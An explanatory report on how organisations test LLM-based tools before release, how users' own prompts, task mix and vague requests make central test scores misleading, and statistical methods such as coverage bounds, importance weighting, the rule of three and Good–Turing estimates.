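# Central testing of AI tools, user-written prompts and the level of human review

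## What is tested centrally, and what do users control?

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Government departments, hospitals and law firms use tools built on these models to summarise files, answer questions about rules and draft letters. A tool's deployer is the organisation that provides it to users and is responsible for its use. Most deployers rent a model from a supplier such as Anthropic or OpenAI and add their own instructions and data.

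Before release, a deployer usually runs a central test, in which its testers try the tool on cases and prompts they chose and count the mistakes. Staff or members of the public then use the tool on other cases, often with prompts that no tester wrote. The deployer therefore has to judge whether the test result also holds for what users get and, depending on that, how much of the tool's output a person should check. The answers vary between tools because deployers differ a great deal in how much of the input they let users control.

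### What reaches the model

A benefits office, for example, might want a short summary of each case file for a caseworker to read before deciding a claim. A file may hold an application form, medical letters, notes of phone calls and earlier decisions. The caseworker might type "summarise this file", but the model receives far more than those three words.

The UK government's *AI Insights* (2025) defines a prompt as the primary input to the model. In the simplest case it is only the user's query, but working tools add other parts. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the builder or deployer wrote and that accompany every request. For the benefits office, these might be "list every change of address with its date" and "do not recommend a decision". A template is a text with gaps that the software fills with the user's entries before sending it to the model. Retrieved data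 are passages that the software finds in the case file or a store of guidance and adds to the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a chat, the prompt also includes the earlier turns of the conversation. The user prompt, which the caseworker writes, is often the shortest part.

The text is sent to the model along with settings. The most important setting is the model and version used. Others limit the length of the reply or set the "temperature", a number that controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely next one. Changing any part of the text or any setting can change the summary. Central control is the share of these parts and settings that the deployer sets and users cannot change.

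### What a central test measures

To test its summariser, the benefits office needs files from its archive to summarise and a rule for scoring the summaries. For example, a summary might fail if it omits or misstates a fact that could change the decision, and pass if it is only clumsily written. The error rate is the share of summaries that fail.

Some tools are easy to score. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from the UK's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a tool the ministry uses to attach one of nine themes, such as "change of address", to each item of incoming post. A tester can compare the tool's label with the one a clerk would have picked. A summary has no single right version, so someone who knows the work has to judge it against the file. Testers who use different scoring rules will get different error rates from the same summaries.

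The error rate also applies only to a particular combination of model version, prompt, settings and kind of file. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for UK public services from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sets two limits for services that deal with eligibility or triage: a minimum of 92% correct outputs on a held-out test set and a maximum of 2% unsupported claims on "representative prompts". If the benefits office wrote the only prompt, that prompt is representative by definition, but if caseworkers write their own, somebody must find out what they type before the second limit can be tested.

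Nava, a US company that builds digital services for government, ran both kinds of evaluation on a chatbot for benefits caseworkers. Nava says that in a randomised trial, researchers showed 125 caseworkers AI-generated answers to hypothetical client questions, which the researchers had written beforehand based on real experience. Nava then piloted the chatbot for 14 weeks in a live benefits tool with 61 caseworkers, without setting the questions in advance.

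Output review is separate from testing and takes place while the tool is in use. A person checks what the tool has produced before anyone relies on it, either for every output (full review) or for a random share (sampled review). In *AI Insights*, the choice depends on the use case, with a human checking "some or all of the time". DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* requires staff who use AI to check the accuracy, reliability and credibility of its output as best they can. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025), a guide from the UK government's communications profession, warns that reviewers may lack the skill or the time, and that little guidance exists on how to train and support them.

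### Five degrees of central control

The benefits office could build its summariser in at least five ways, ranging from a tool in which the caseworker types nothing to one in which the office has written nothing.

| Degree | What happens in the benefits office | What the deployer fixes | What the user fixes | What the central test examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed prompt, run automatically | Every new file gets a summary | Model, instructions, settings, which documents go in | Nothing; only the file varies | The one prompt, on a sample of files |
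| 2. Fixed prompt with fields | The caseworker picks a benefit type and a period | All of the above except the field values | The field values | The template with some or all values, on a sample of files |
| 3. Library of editable prompts | The caseworker picks "summarise medical evidence" and may reword it | Model, starting text of each prompt | Choice of prompt, any edits | The prompts as first written, if anyone tested them |
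| 4. Open chat on a system prompt | The caseworker asks anything about the file | Model, system prompt, often a store of reference documents | The whole user prompt, follow-up questions, often uploads | Sample questions of the kinds the testers thought of |
| 5. General-purpose assistant | The caseworker opens the file in an office assistant and asks | Choice of product, access rights | Instructions and material | Mostly the supplier's own general tests |

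The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool is similar to the fully fixed version. It condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, and nothing in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) suggests that decision-makers type any instructions. During two eight-week pilots in 2024, technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker used it, and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This error rate comes from real files, but the department chose two decision-making units because they were available, and it cautions that they may not be typical. It also compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found similar quality. That comparison is weaker evidence about the summaries themselves, since a decision-maker who reads the whole transcript can reach a sound decision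 despite a bad summary.

The summariser went live on 27 April 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records a parliamentary question about the risk of faulty summaries reaching caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that the department regularly checks interviews and decisions. He mentioned no specialist who reads each summary first. On his account, caseworkers now check the individual summaries they use, a job previously done by a specialist. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a critical report from a campaign group, states that the Home Office refused to disclose the prompt, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

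A tool with fields to fill in gives the user a little more say. The UK's Department for Business and Trade launched one on business.gov.uk in August 2025. A business owner enters a profile and gets a summary of grants, loans and investments that might suit. The software puts the entries into a query template, searches a store of funding descriptions for the closest matches and passes those to the model with a system prompt. *Launching DBT's first public-facing AI feature* (2025) explains that the team left out free-text input because it could bring in personal data unnecessarily or draw answers on any topic. No official checks the summaries before the public sees them, and the team accepted that it was giving up some expert control over the output, so it limited what users could enter.

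Fields with fixed options also limit the number of possible prompts. If the benefits office offers six benefit types and three lengths, its testers can run all eighteen prompts, though not on every file. If the form also had a free-text box ("anything to focus on?"), they could no longer test every prompt.

How much central control a prompt library provides depends on what its owner did with each prompt. The UK government's AI Knowledge Hub publishes prompts submitted by public servants and marks some of them "Verified", including prompts for a risk register and a stakeholder map. Australia's public-service training body, the APS Academy, recommends the library to its own staff. Its page *UK Government Knowledge Hub prompt library* defines a verified prompt as one that professionals in the subject have reviewed and approved. It advises caution with unverified prompts and tells users to check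 the results of both kinds. People who submit prompts tell the Hub what level of verification each has had, and "colleagues agree with results" is one of the suggested answers. The Hub reviews every submission and "may" test or edit it. Neither body connects the mark with a set of test cases, an error rate or a model version. The mark therefore shows that a specialist has approved a prompt's wording, which is useful but much less than a central test.

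Users then change the wording, so even a thorough test of the original prompt would not cover their adapted versions. The Hub asks submitters to explain how people customise each prompt. The *Prompt Library* from Defra, the UK's environment department, goes further and presents its prompts as guides to adapt rather than text to use verbatim.

Assist, the UK government communicators' own AI tool, combines a library of more than 50 ready-made prompts with an open chat. (Tools often mix degrees of user control; ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's medical-records assistant, pairs fixed automations with a chat.) The Cabinet Office's public record for Assist describes a system prompt specific to government communications and a small library of official guidance that each user can switch on or off. So users control part of the retrieved data as well as the question. Specialists in the profession split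 the official documents into passages by hand, while software automatically splits whatever a user uploads.

In early central testing of Assist, the team compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 through user feedback and head-to-head contests, weighing quality against cost. Such comparisons can identify the preferred model without producing an error rate for any particular task. For the current model's performance, the Cabinet Office refers readers to the system card from its supplier, Anthropic, which gives a general account of Anthropic's own testing. The team also worked through more than 50 uses of the tool and attached safeguards to them, but users can write many different prompts for a single use, such as drafting a press release. The roughly 6,500 people with access are responsible for the output. Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025) tells them to check facts against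 official sources and to treat the output as a first draft.

Open chats can be much narrower or much more basic than Assist. The Home Office's Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions using only the department's notes on conditions in particular countries, and decision-makers must still open the full note. In a late-2024 pilot, users rated the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries, a figure that depends on both the questions they asked and their own scoring. According to Government Executive (2025), a news outlet for US federal staff, the Social Security Administration gave its employees a more basic chatbot, with no connection to other agency applications, and told them to validate its responses. The agency logs everything they type, so its administrators can see the prompts afterwards.

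With a general-purpose assistant, the deployer mainly decides who gets access. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* from Australia's Department of Social Services lists Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and a separate Microsoft Copilot among the systems in use. The approved use for the latter is to analyse, summarise and structure information for administering grants. This gives the department some central control over the type of task, but not over the wording of prompts. The material the model receives is harder to predict. *AI Insights* warns that such an assistant may reach any data its user can reach, so two caseworkers who type the same request may send the model different documents. The supplier could not have tested the assistant on the benefits office's files, and the office may never have run a test of its own.

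### What changes after the test

Even with a fixed prompt, the benefits office's automatic summariser will receive files with handwriting, languages and combinations of benefits that the archive sample lacked. DWP's post-sorting tool needs no prompt from its agents, but DWP writes in its public record that it keeps tuning the tool because the post it receives is so varied. Language models are also probabilistic, so at most settings the same file and prompt can yield two different summaries.

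The model can also change. Assist's team chose among earlier models, but by October 2025 the tool was running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The deployer made that change and could test first, as *AI Insights* requires before any change of model. A supplier can also alter or replace a model on its own schedule. Many suppliers let customers keep a named version for a while, but they eventually retire old versions.

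CDDO treats changes to prompts, reference documents and models as reasons to test again. For services that deal with eligibility or triage, an edit to the prompt goes to a change board and then to a small share of traffic before general release. New reference documents go to a panel of subject experts. When the supplier changes the model, the service should pause until the deployer has validated it again. CDDO rules out silent updates at every level of risk. The underlying reason, according to the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, is that AI systems have no "final version" to validate against. However, a deployer can only pause the service if it knows about the change, and a benefits office that rents its model may have to rely on the supplier to announce it.

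## What does a test score say about prompts that were not tested?

Even if the benefits office keeps the model, the system prompt and the settings exactly as they were in its central test, the score can mislead, because caseworkers will ask for things that the testers did not.

Suppose that before release, the testers try the office's case-file tool on 1,200 cases, asking for a summary of a file in 900 and a timeline of the claimant's benefits in the other 300. They find a mistake that matters in 24 outputs, an error rate of 2%. The office then gives caseworkers the tool as an open chat.

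### What the 2% refers to

A test score is evidence about the requests from which the test cases were drawn. If the office had drawn its 1,200 cases at random from all the requests caseworkers would ever make, the 2% error rate in the test would be a fair estimate of the rate in use. Another random 1,200 cases might still, by chance, contain 16 errors or 32. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 24 errors in 1,200 cases, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.0%. A service with a 2% ceiling, like the one CDDO sets for unsupported claims, could therefore have an error rate of exactly 2% in testing and still exceed the limit in use.

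Researchers call the step from a test score to new cases a generalization inference. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what test scores can support, this inference applies to new cases from the same population and requires, among other things, that the test data be independent of the model. The benefits office would break that condition if its engineers reworded the system prompt until the score on the 1,200 cases was good and then reported that score.

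The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular questions in a test, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because the testers could have picked other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly on the broader universe.

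NIST also separates two sources of variation in a score. A tool may answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next, or it may reliably handle some questions and reliably fail on others. On two sets of test questions, one about small tables of data and one about formal logic, the models NIST studied averaged roughly 83%. On the table questions, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. If the case-file tool behaves as the models did on the table questions, running the same 1,200 cases ten times will mostly reproduce the same failures, and the office would learn more from testing new files.

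Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. The office has to find out separately whether caseworkers' requests are similar enough.

### Three ways in which use can differ from the test

A caseworker may ask for a tested task in different words. For example, the testers may have typed "Summarise this file for a decision on the claim", while the caseworker types "gist of this pls, esp anything since march". A good answer to either prompt would contain much the same facts, but the model may produce a worse or better summary from the caseworker's wording. Finding out which requires measuring the model's performance on prompts that users wrote themselves.

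Caseworkers may also ask for other tasks, such as drafting a letter that refuses a claim or working out whether a claimant's savings exceed the limit. None of the 1,200 cases involved these tasks, so the test provides no direct evidence about them.

The last difference is the standard for a correct answer. Suppose the testers passed any summary with the facts needed for a first decision, but an appeals officer also needs the date of every phone call. If 60 of the summaries that passed leave out such a date, the appeals officer would count 84 errors in the same 1,200 outputs, an error rate of 7% instead of 2%. A larger test with the same standard would not reveal the gap, but the office could find it with little effort by asking appeals officers to score some of the outputs it already has.

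Statisticians group these differences another way. They call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines this formally, and *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) treats it as a special case of distribution shift. New wording, new tasks and unfamiliar files all change the inputs, and files do so even when the prompt is fixed. A new standard changes the right answers, so it falls outside covariate shift, and the correction for a changed mix of requests, described below, does not help with it.

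### The coverage formula

Coverage is the share of real use that falls within the tested task types. It links the error rate in use to what the office knows and does not know:

**error rate in use = coverage × error rate on covered tasks + (1 − coverage) × error rate on the rest**

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) prove the same relation for accuracy in *Blind-Spot Mass*. Their proof uses only the law of total probability, under which an overall rate is the average of the rates in each part, weighted by the size of each part. The formula therefore holds for any tool and any way of dividing its use in two.

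Now suppose the caseworkers have used the open chat for a month, and the office finds that 70% of their requests fall within the tested task types, summaries and timelines. It checks a sample of the replies to those requests and finds that 5% are wrong, a higher rate than in the central test. Nobody has checked the replies to the other 30%. In every 1,000 requests, then, 700 belong to tested types and produce 35 errors, and the other 300 could produce anywhere from 0 to 300 errors. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%.

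| Error rate on the untested 30% | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 33.5% |

More test cases of the same kind would not narrow this range. If the office tested 12,000 summaries and timelines and found 240 errors, the score would still be 2%, and its interval would shrink from 1.3–3.0% to about 1.8–2.3%. The overall rate in use could still be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%, because the width of that range, 30 percentage points, equals the uncovered share.

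A small random sample of the untested requests can remove most of the uncertainty that 10,800 extra summaries and timelines did not reduce. Suppose the office draws 60 requests at random from the untested 30% and finds 9 wrong replies. That is an error rate of 15%, with a wide interval of about 8% to 26%. Putting that interval into the formula, and taking the other figures as exact, gives an overall error rate between about 6% and 11%.

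General-purpose models handle many kinds of office work, so an office might reasonably guess that a tool tested on writing summaries will draft letters about as well. That may be right, but the evidence has to come from outside the central test, such as from the supplier's tests or a trial elsewhere. There is also reason to expect worse results on untested tasks, because testers tend to pick tasks for which the builders designed the tool and supplied data, while users also bring tasks for which it lacks what it needs. For example, a question about savings limits may call for guidance that nobody loaded.

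The 70% also depends on how finely the office divides requests into types. Pal and colleagues show this with recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Their data had 14 distinct states when they counted only the activity, such as walking, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of the movement. Because the same 1,533 recordings were spread over more states, a larger share of use fell into states with too few examples. Similarly, if the benefits office split "summaries" by benefit, by length of file and by whether the file contains medical letters, its 900 test cases might miss many of the combinations. Broad types make coverage look high, but they shift the uncertainty to the error rate on covered tasks, where it is harder to notice.

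Their main result needs some care for the same reason. They report that about 95% of use lies in states with fewer than five examples, both for the motion sensors and for a set of hospital records. The hospital set has only 275 admissions, which they sorted by diagnosis code. At most 55 codes could have reached five examples each, so the hospital figure may reflect the size of the sample as much as anything about hospitals. Both figures measure how much use remains unchecked, and the model does not necessarily fail in those states.

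### When the office knows the mix of use

Sometimes the test covers the right task types in the wrong proportions. Suppose 9 of the 24 errors in the central test were in the 900 summaries (1%) and 15 were in the 300 timelines (5%). The overall error rate is 2% because the testers made three-quarters of the cases summaries. If 40% of the covered requests in actual use are summaries and 60% are timelines, the office can recalculate the rate as 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%.

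Statisticians call this importance weighting. Each test case gets a weight equal to its type's share of use divided by that type's share of the test. A summary counts as 40/75, or about 0.53 of a case, and a timeline counts as 60/25, or 2.4 cases. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who described covariate shift in 2000. Researchers mostly use the weights to train models, but the survey also covers their use in validation, where errors on held-out data count in proportion to how common each input will be. The office's recalculation is a simple version of this validation method.

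The method assumes that the error rate within each type is the same in use as in the test. The office can check this assumption because it found 5% errors on covered requests in real use, while the weighted estimate was 3.4%. The difference might come from caseworkers' wording, harder files or chance, since the weighted estimate has an interval of roughly 1.9% to 4.9%. Correcting the mix of types accounts for part of the rise from 2% to 5%, and the rest is unexplained.

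Weighting becomes unreliable when use is concentrated where the test had few cases. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) describes how most weights then shrink towards zero while a few grow very large. Suppose only 12 of the 1,200 test cases were timelines. Because timelines make up 60% of covered use, each would count as 60 cases, and one extra error among the 12 would raise the overall estimate by five percentage points.

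The method fails for any type of prompt with no test cases. If letters of refusal make up 10% of use but none of the test, their weight would be ten divided by zero. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states the general condition that any input possible in use must have had some chance of appearing in the sample. An analyst can still get a figure by dropping the types without test cases and rescaling the rest to 100%, but this relies on the unstated assumption that letters of refusal go wrong as often as summaries and timelines do.

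The weights also go out of date. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* deals with populations that change in response to a model, as people do when they adjust an application to suit a scoring system. Users of an office tool are likely to change in a similar way. Caseworkers who find its timelines unreliable will stop asking for them, and those who hear that it drafts good letters will start asking for letters. The mix of prompts counted in the first month may therefore be inaccurate by the sixth.

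### What a test without errors shows

When a central test finds no errors of a particular kind, the true rate of those errors may still be above zero. For example, testers might check 300 cases for a serious mistake, the inclusion of a fact from another claimant's file, and find none even if the tool occasionally makes it.

If one output in every 100 contained such a mistake, each case would have a 0.99 chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 were clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A true rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb for doctors. If an event happens in none of *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) derive the rule in *Probability of adverse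 events that have not yet occurred* by setting (1 − rate)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the rate, which is very close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30.

They wrote for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. The rule gave upper limits on the injury rate of between 0.4% and 12%, depending on the series, so some of these clean records were weak evidence of safety. For the benefits office, an upper limit of 1% on 40,000 outputs a year would still allow 400 outputs containing another person's data. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 clean cases.

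The rule assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population of interest. Running ten prompts on each of 30 files produces 300 cases, but they are not independent. If the mistake depends mainly on the file, the effective number of cases is closer to 30 and the limit closer to 10%. The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed the mistake. If they would catch only half of such mistakes, the limit for 300 independent cases doubles from 1% to 2%. A test with no mistakes on summaries and timelines gives a limit on the error rate for those tasks only.

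In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object to the common practice of treating the rule of three's upper limit as an estimate. Their example is the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare, serious disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule puts the test's false-alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. If that limit is used as the actual rate, the baby has a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. When they combined the test's record with what medical experts already knew about such tests, they got a lower false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000, and a 5.3% chance of the disorder, about three times the chance calculated from the supposedly cautious limit.

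Their advice is to use all the available information and report the whole range of plausible rates. This is good advice when there is earlier evidence to use, as with a medical test that resembles older ones. A deployer with a newly released model has less evidence, and two experts may honestly start from very different guesses. The 3/*n* limit is still useful for showing which error rates a test with no errors cannot rule out, as long as nobody uses it as the expected error rate in a staffing plan.

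### Task types that have not come up yet

The office could respond to its 70% coverage by writing test cases for every task type in its log of real requests. Some later requests would still be of a type not in the log. A simple tally of the log would not reveal this, because the shares of the observed types already add up to 100%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the total probability of the unseen types the "missing mass".

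The standard estimate of the missing mass is the number of task types that occur exactly once in the log, divided by the number of logged prompts. If the office sorts 1,000 logged prompts into task types and 80 of the types occur exactly once, the estimate is that about 8% of future prompts will be of a type not in the log.

In the log of 1,000 prompts, 80 were the only ones of their type, so each was new relative to the other 999. The next prompt to arrive should therefore have about the same chance, 8%, of being of a new type.

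The formula is known as the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025). Turing had shown Good a simple justification, but Good forgot the details and published a different one.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives the example of a sample of nearly 44,000 words of American newspaper English. It contained 6,001 different words, about half of which occurred only once. About 6.7% of the words in later reading would still be new to a foreigner who learned all 6,001. If the foreigner learned only the 3,025 words that occurred more than once, the share of unknown words would rise to about 11.6%.

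The benefits office faces the same choice about its 80 one-off task types. Suppose another 40 types appear exactly twice in the log. By Good's method, leaving the one-off types out of the test raises the uncovered share from 8% to about 16%, because the formula adds the 80 prompts from types seen twice to the 80 from types seen once. Whether to write 80 more sets of test cases to cover those eight points depends on how harmful the mistakes could be.

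Even if the office tested every type of prompt in the log, it would not know the error rate on types missing from the log. If the tested types made up 92% of prompts and had a 5% error rate, the overall rate would lie between 4.6% and 12.6%. That range is much narrower than 3.5% to 33.5%, but the office could not narrow it further by rereading the same 1,000 prompts.

The 8% estimate has its own margin of error, and Chang and colleagues compare several ways to calculate it. One adds the number of types seen once to twice the number seen twice, takes the square root, multiplies by 1.96 and divides by the number of prompts in the log. With 80 types seen once and 40 seen twice, that comes to about 2.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5.5% to 10.5%. When few types occur only once, they recommend a different interval. If no types occurred only once, the estimate would be zero and the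 upper limit about 3.7/*n*, or 0.37% for 1,000 prompts. This follows the same logic as the rule of three, with a slightly stricter cut-off.

How the office sorts the prompts matters more than any of this. If its software files "summarise the medical evidence" and "what do the doctors say" under different types, it will count many one-off types that are only rewordings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the same estimate to sets of text, notes that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of one-offs, so the result is an upper bound on novelty. A log with 200 apparent one-offs instead of 80 would put the share of new types at 20%. Very broad types make the estimate too low. If the only types are "writing" and "looking things up", it falls to zero and is meaningless. The types should be narrow enough that a good result on some requests of a type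 is a reason to expect a good result on the others.

The estimate also assumes that the log is a random sample of future use. This is false if the log comes from a pilot whose volunteers are keener or more skilled than the colleagues who get the tool later, or if one caseworker sent the same request 200 times in an afternoon. A change in the benefit rules can invalidate the estimate within a day if caseworkers start asking about a payment that did not exist when the office collected its prompts.

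## How do users' prompts differ from test prompts, and what does that do to the output?

In the benefits office's first month, 5% of the replies to covered requests were wrong, compared with 2% in the central test. The different mix of summaries and timelines explained part of the rise, and the caseworkers' own prompts may explain some of the rest. Testers know what the tool needs and have time to revise their requests, so they write complete ones. Caseworkers type between phone calls, leave out details that seem obvious to them, and add them in later messages. Researchers can measure the effect of these habits by keeping the task the same and changing only the prompt.

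### The same request in different words

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples, and found that earlier, freely downloadable language models could be highly sensitive to it. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues argued that a score from a single prompt format can misrepresent how good a model is.

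Identical requests can also produce different outputs, even on hosted services that should return the same one each time, according to the literature review in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026). A researcher who tries two wordings once each on a few cases therefore cannot tell the effect of the wording from this variation. Separating the two requires repeating each prompt many times or using many cases.

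In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts with each model. One prompt only asked for the answer, another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and the last told it to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, a statistical test for equivalence placed every difference between prompts within two percentage points.

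In the same experiment, a small test made one small model look much more sensitive to prompt wording than a larger test did. The model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts on a separate set of 77 questions, but 63%, 62% and 63% on the 1,037 questions. A benefits office that tried three wordings on 77 files could be misled in the same way.

A multiple-choice law school question is about the easiest case for a model that has to cope with different wordings, because it contains everything needed to answer it and has one correct option. But strong models were also consistent in a medical setting. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models that read medical images along with text, using four equivalent wordings in different styles of clinical documentation. Agreement between the wordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and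 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.964 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.947 for GPT-5. Two weaker downloadable models reached only 0.391 and 0.046, but they were tested in a different set-up, so the values are not directly comparable. Agreement measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer four times scores 1.

Wording matters more when the task leaves room for judgement. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to pick and rank 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates, using identical data each time. Each prompt gave highly stable lists from run to run. Yet for some models, two similarly worded prompts gave lists with almost no genes in common, while for others the lists nearly matched. Repeating the central test with only the testers' own prompt would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording.

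It might be reasonable for a model's output to change somewhat with the style of a prompt, since a rambling message can bury a symptom that a tidy one puts first. Comparing models with clinicians helps to judge how much change is too much. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) made this comparison using short patient descriptions, rewritten to change the gender, style or format but keep the clinical content. When gender or style changed, the models altered their treatment recommendations more often than clinicians did.

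In government work, the part of a prompt left open to interpretation is often a single word. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh imagine an official who asks for the "best approach" to traffic congestion and gets an argument for charging drivers. The official then asks how to cut congestion while limiting costs for poorer commuters, and gets an argument for more public transport. Both answers are factually defensible, so a tester who counts factual errors would pass both. This invented example shows only that an error rate can miss the effect of a prompt altogether.

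### What the request leaves out

The official's first question left out whose interests counted, which is a different problem from wording a complete question oddly. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, uses "prompt sensitivity" for changes in behaviour when the same task is worded differently, and "specification fragility" for failures when the request is vague, incomplete or relies on something implicit. The strongest models of 2025 showed little prompt sensitivity, at least on questions with one right answer, but even the strongest models of autumn 2026 still show a good deal of specification fragility.

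The best evidence comes from Zhang and Coston (2026), who asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts a risk from past records in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* In one of their three settings, hotline workers deciding whether to investigate a report about a child need to know how likely another report is if nobody investigates. But the records include families who were investigated and received services, which may have lowered their later risk. Code that learns from all the records could therefore rate some children as safe who were safe only because somebody stepped in. One remedy is to learn only from cases that nobody investigated.

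Each model received seven versions of the request, each repeated 30 times in every setting. The least detailed version described the data and the general area of work. Another also explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, but did not name the remedy. The table shows the share of responses whose code dealt with the problem.

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026, bare request | Same models, use explained | Five newer models tested in September 2026, bare request | Same models, use explained |
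|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer group comprised GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models could do the task, since they reached 99% or more when the purpose was explained. Without the explanation, they mostly failed in two of the three settings. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment figure is higher because researchers have written so much about that dataset, which may have been in the models' training data.

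In 57% of the newer models' responses to bare child-welfare prompts, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not account for it. Most of these responses (63 of 86) included a warning that the predictions did not show what the risk would be without an investigation. Users get the wrong predictions if they copy the code instead of reading the warning and asking again.

The study covers one methodological trap in one kind of technical work, so its percentages don't apply to summaries of case files. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses and nobody ran the code, although its verdicts on the newer models matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 checked cases. The pattern is still likely to carry over to case files. A caseworker preparing an appeal may type "summarise this file" without mentioning the appeal, because it is the only thing she is working on that morning. Testers with a list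 of purposes would have included it.

If the newest models need a plain account of the purpose, the deploying office can write one into the system prompt. This works for purposes that all users share, such as "these summaries support decisions on claims". The appeals officer would still have to state her own purpose, or the office could add a button for it.

### Details that arrive one message at a time

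Users who notice that something is missing often add it in the next message. The tool then has all the information, but its output can still be worse than if they had sent everything at once.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions from standard tests into pieces. A school maths puzzle about making snowballs, for example, became five short messages. The first asked how long the job would take, and the others gave the hourly rate, the target, the rate of melting and some background. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 90% when the whole instruction came at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Performance fell even in conversations of two turns.

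The models tended to propose a full answer too early, guess at missing details and then build on their own wrong attempts. Performance on a model's best run of a conversation fell only a little, but the gap between its best and worst runs grew a great deal, so the same exchange could go well for one caseworker and badly for her colleague.

Simulated users are an obvious weak point. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulation produces passive users who never correct a model's wrong assumption, and shows that rewriting the user's input recovers much of the loss. Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the real problem, because their conversations always stayed on topic and ended with enough information to solve the task. Both points are fair, since a real caseworker would object if the summary covered the wrong benefit,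 but might also forget to give a date that the simulated user always supplied. The simulation can't show which effect is larger.

Models have improved since, by uneven amounts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the method with 627 instructions on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They could score 2,989 pairs of instruction and model both with the instruction given whole and with it given in pieces. In 977 of these pairs, about a third, the model did clearly worse when the instruction came in pieces. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task. A better score on complete instructions did not imply a smaller loss in conversation, which matters to anyone who picks a model by its score in a central test of single requests.

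They also tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. When they replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the harm was concentrated in certain replies. In 64% of 237 conversations that had gone wrong, blanking out one particular reply improved the result.

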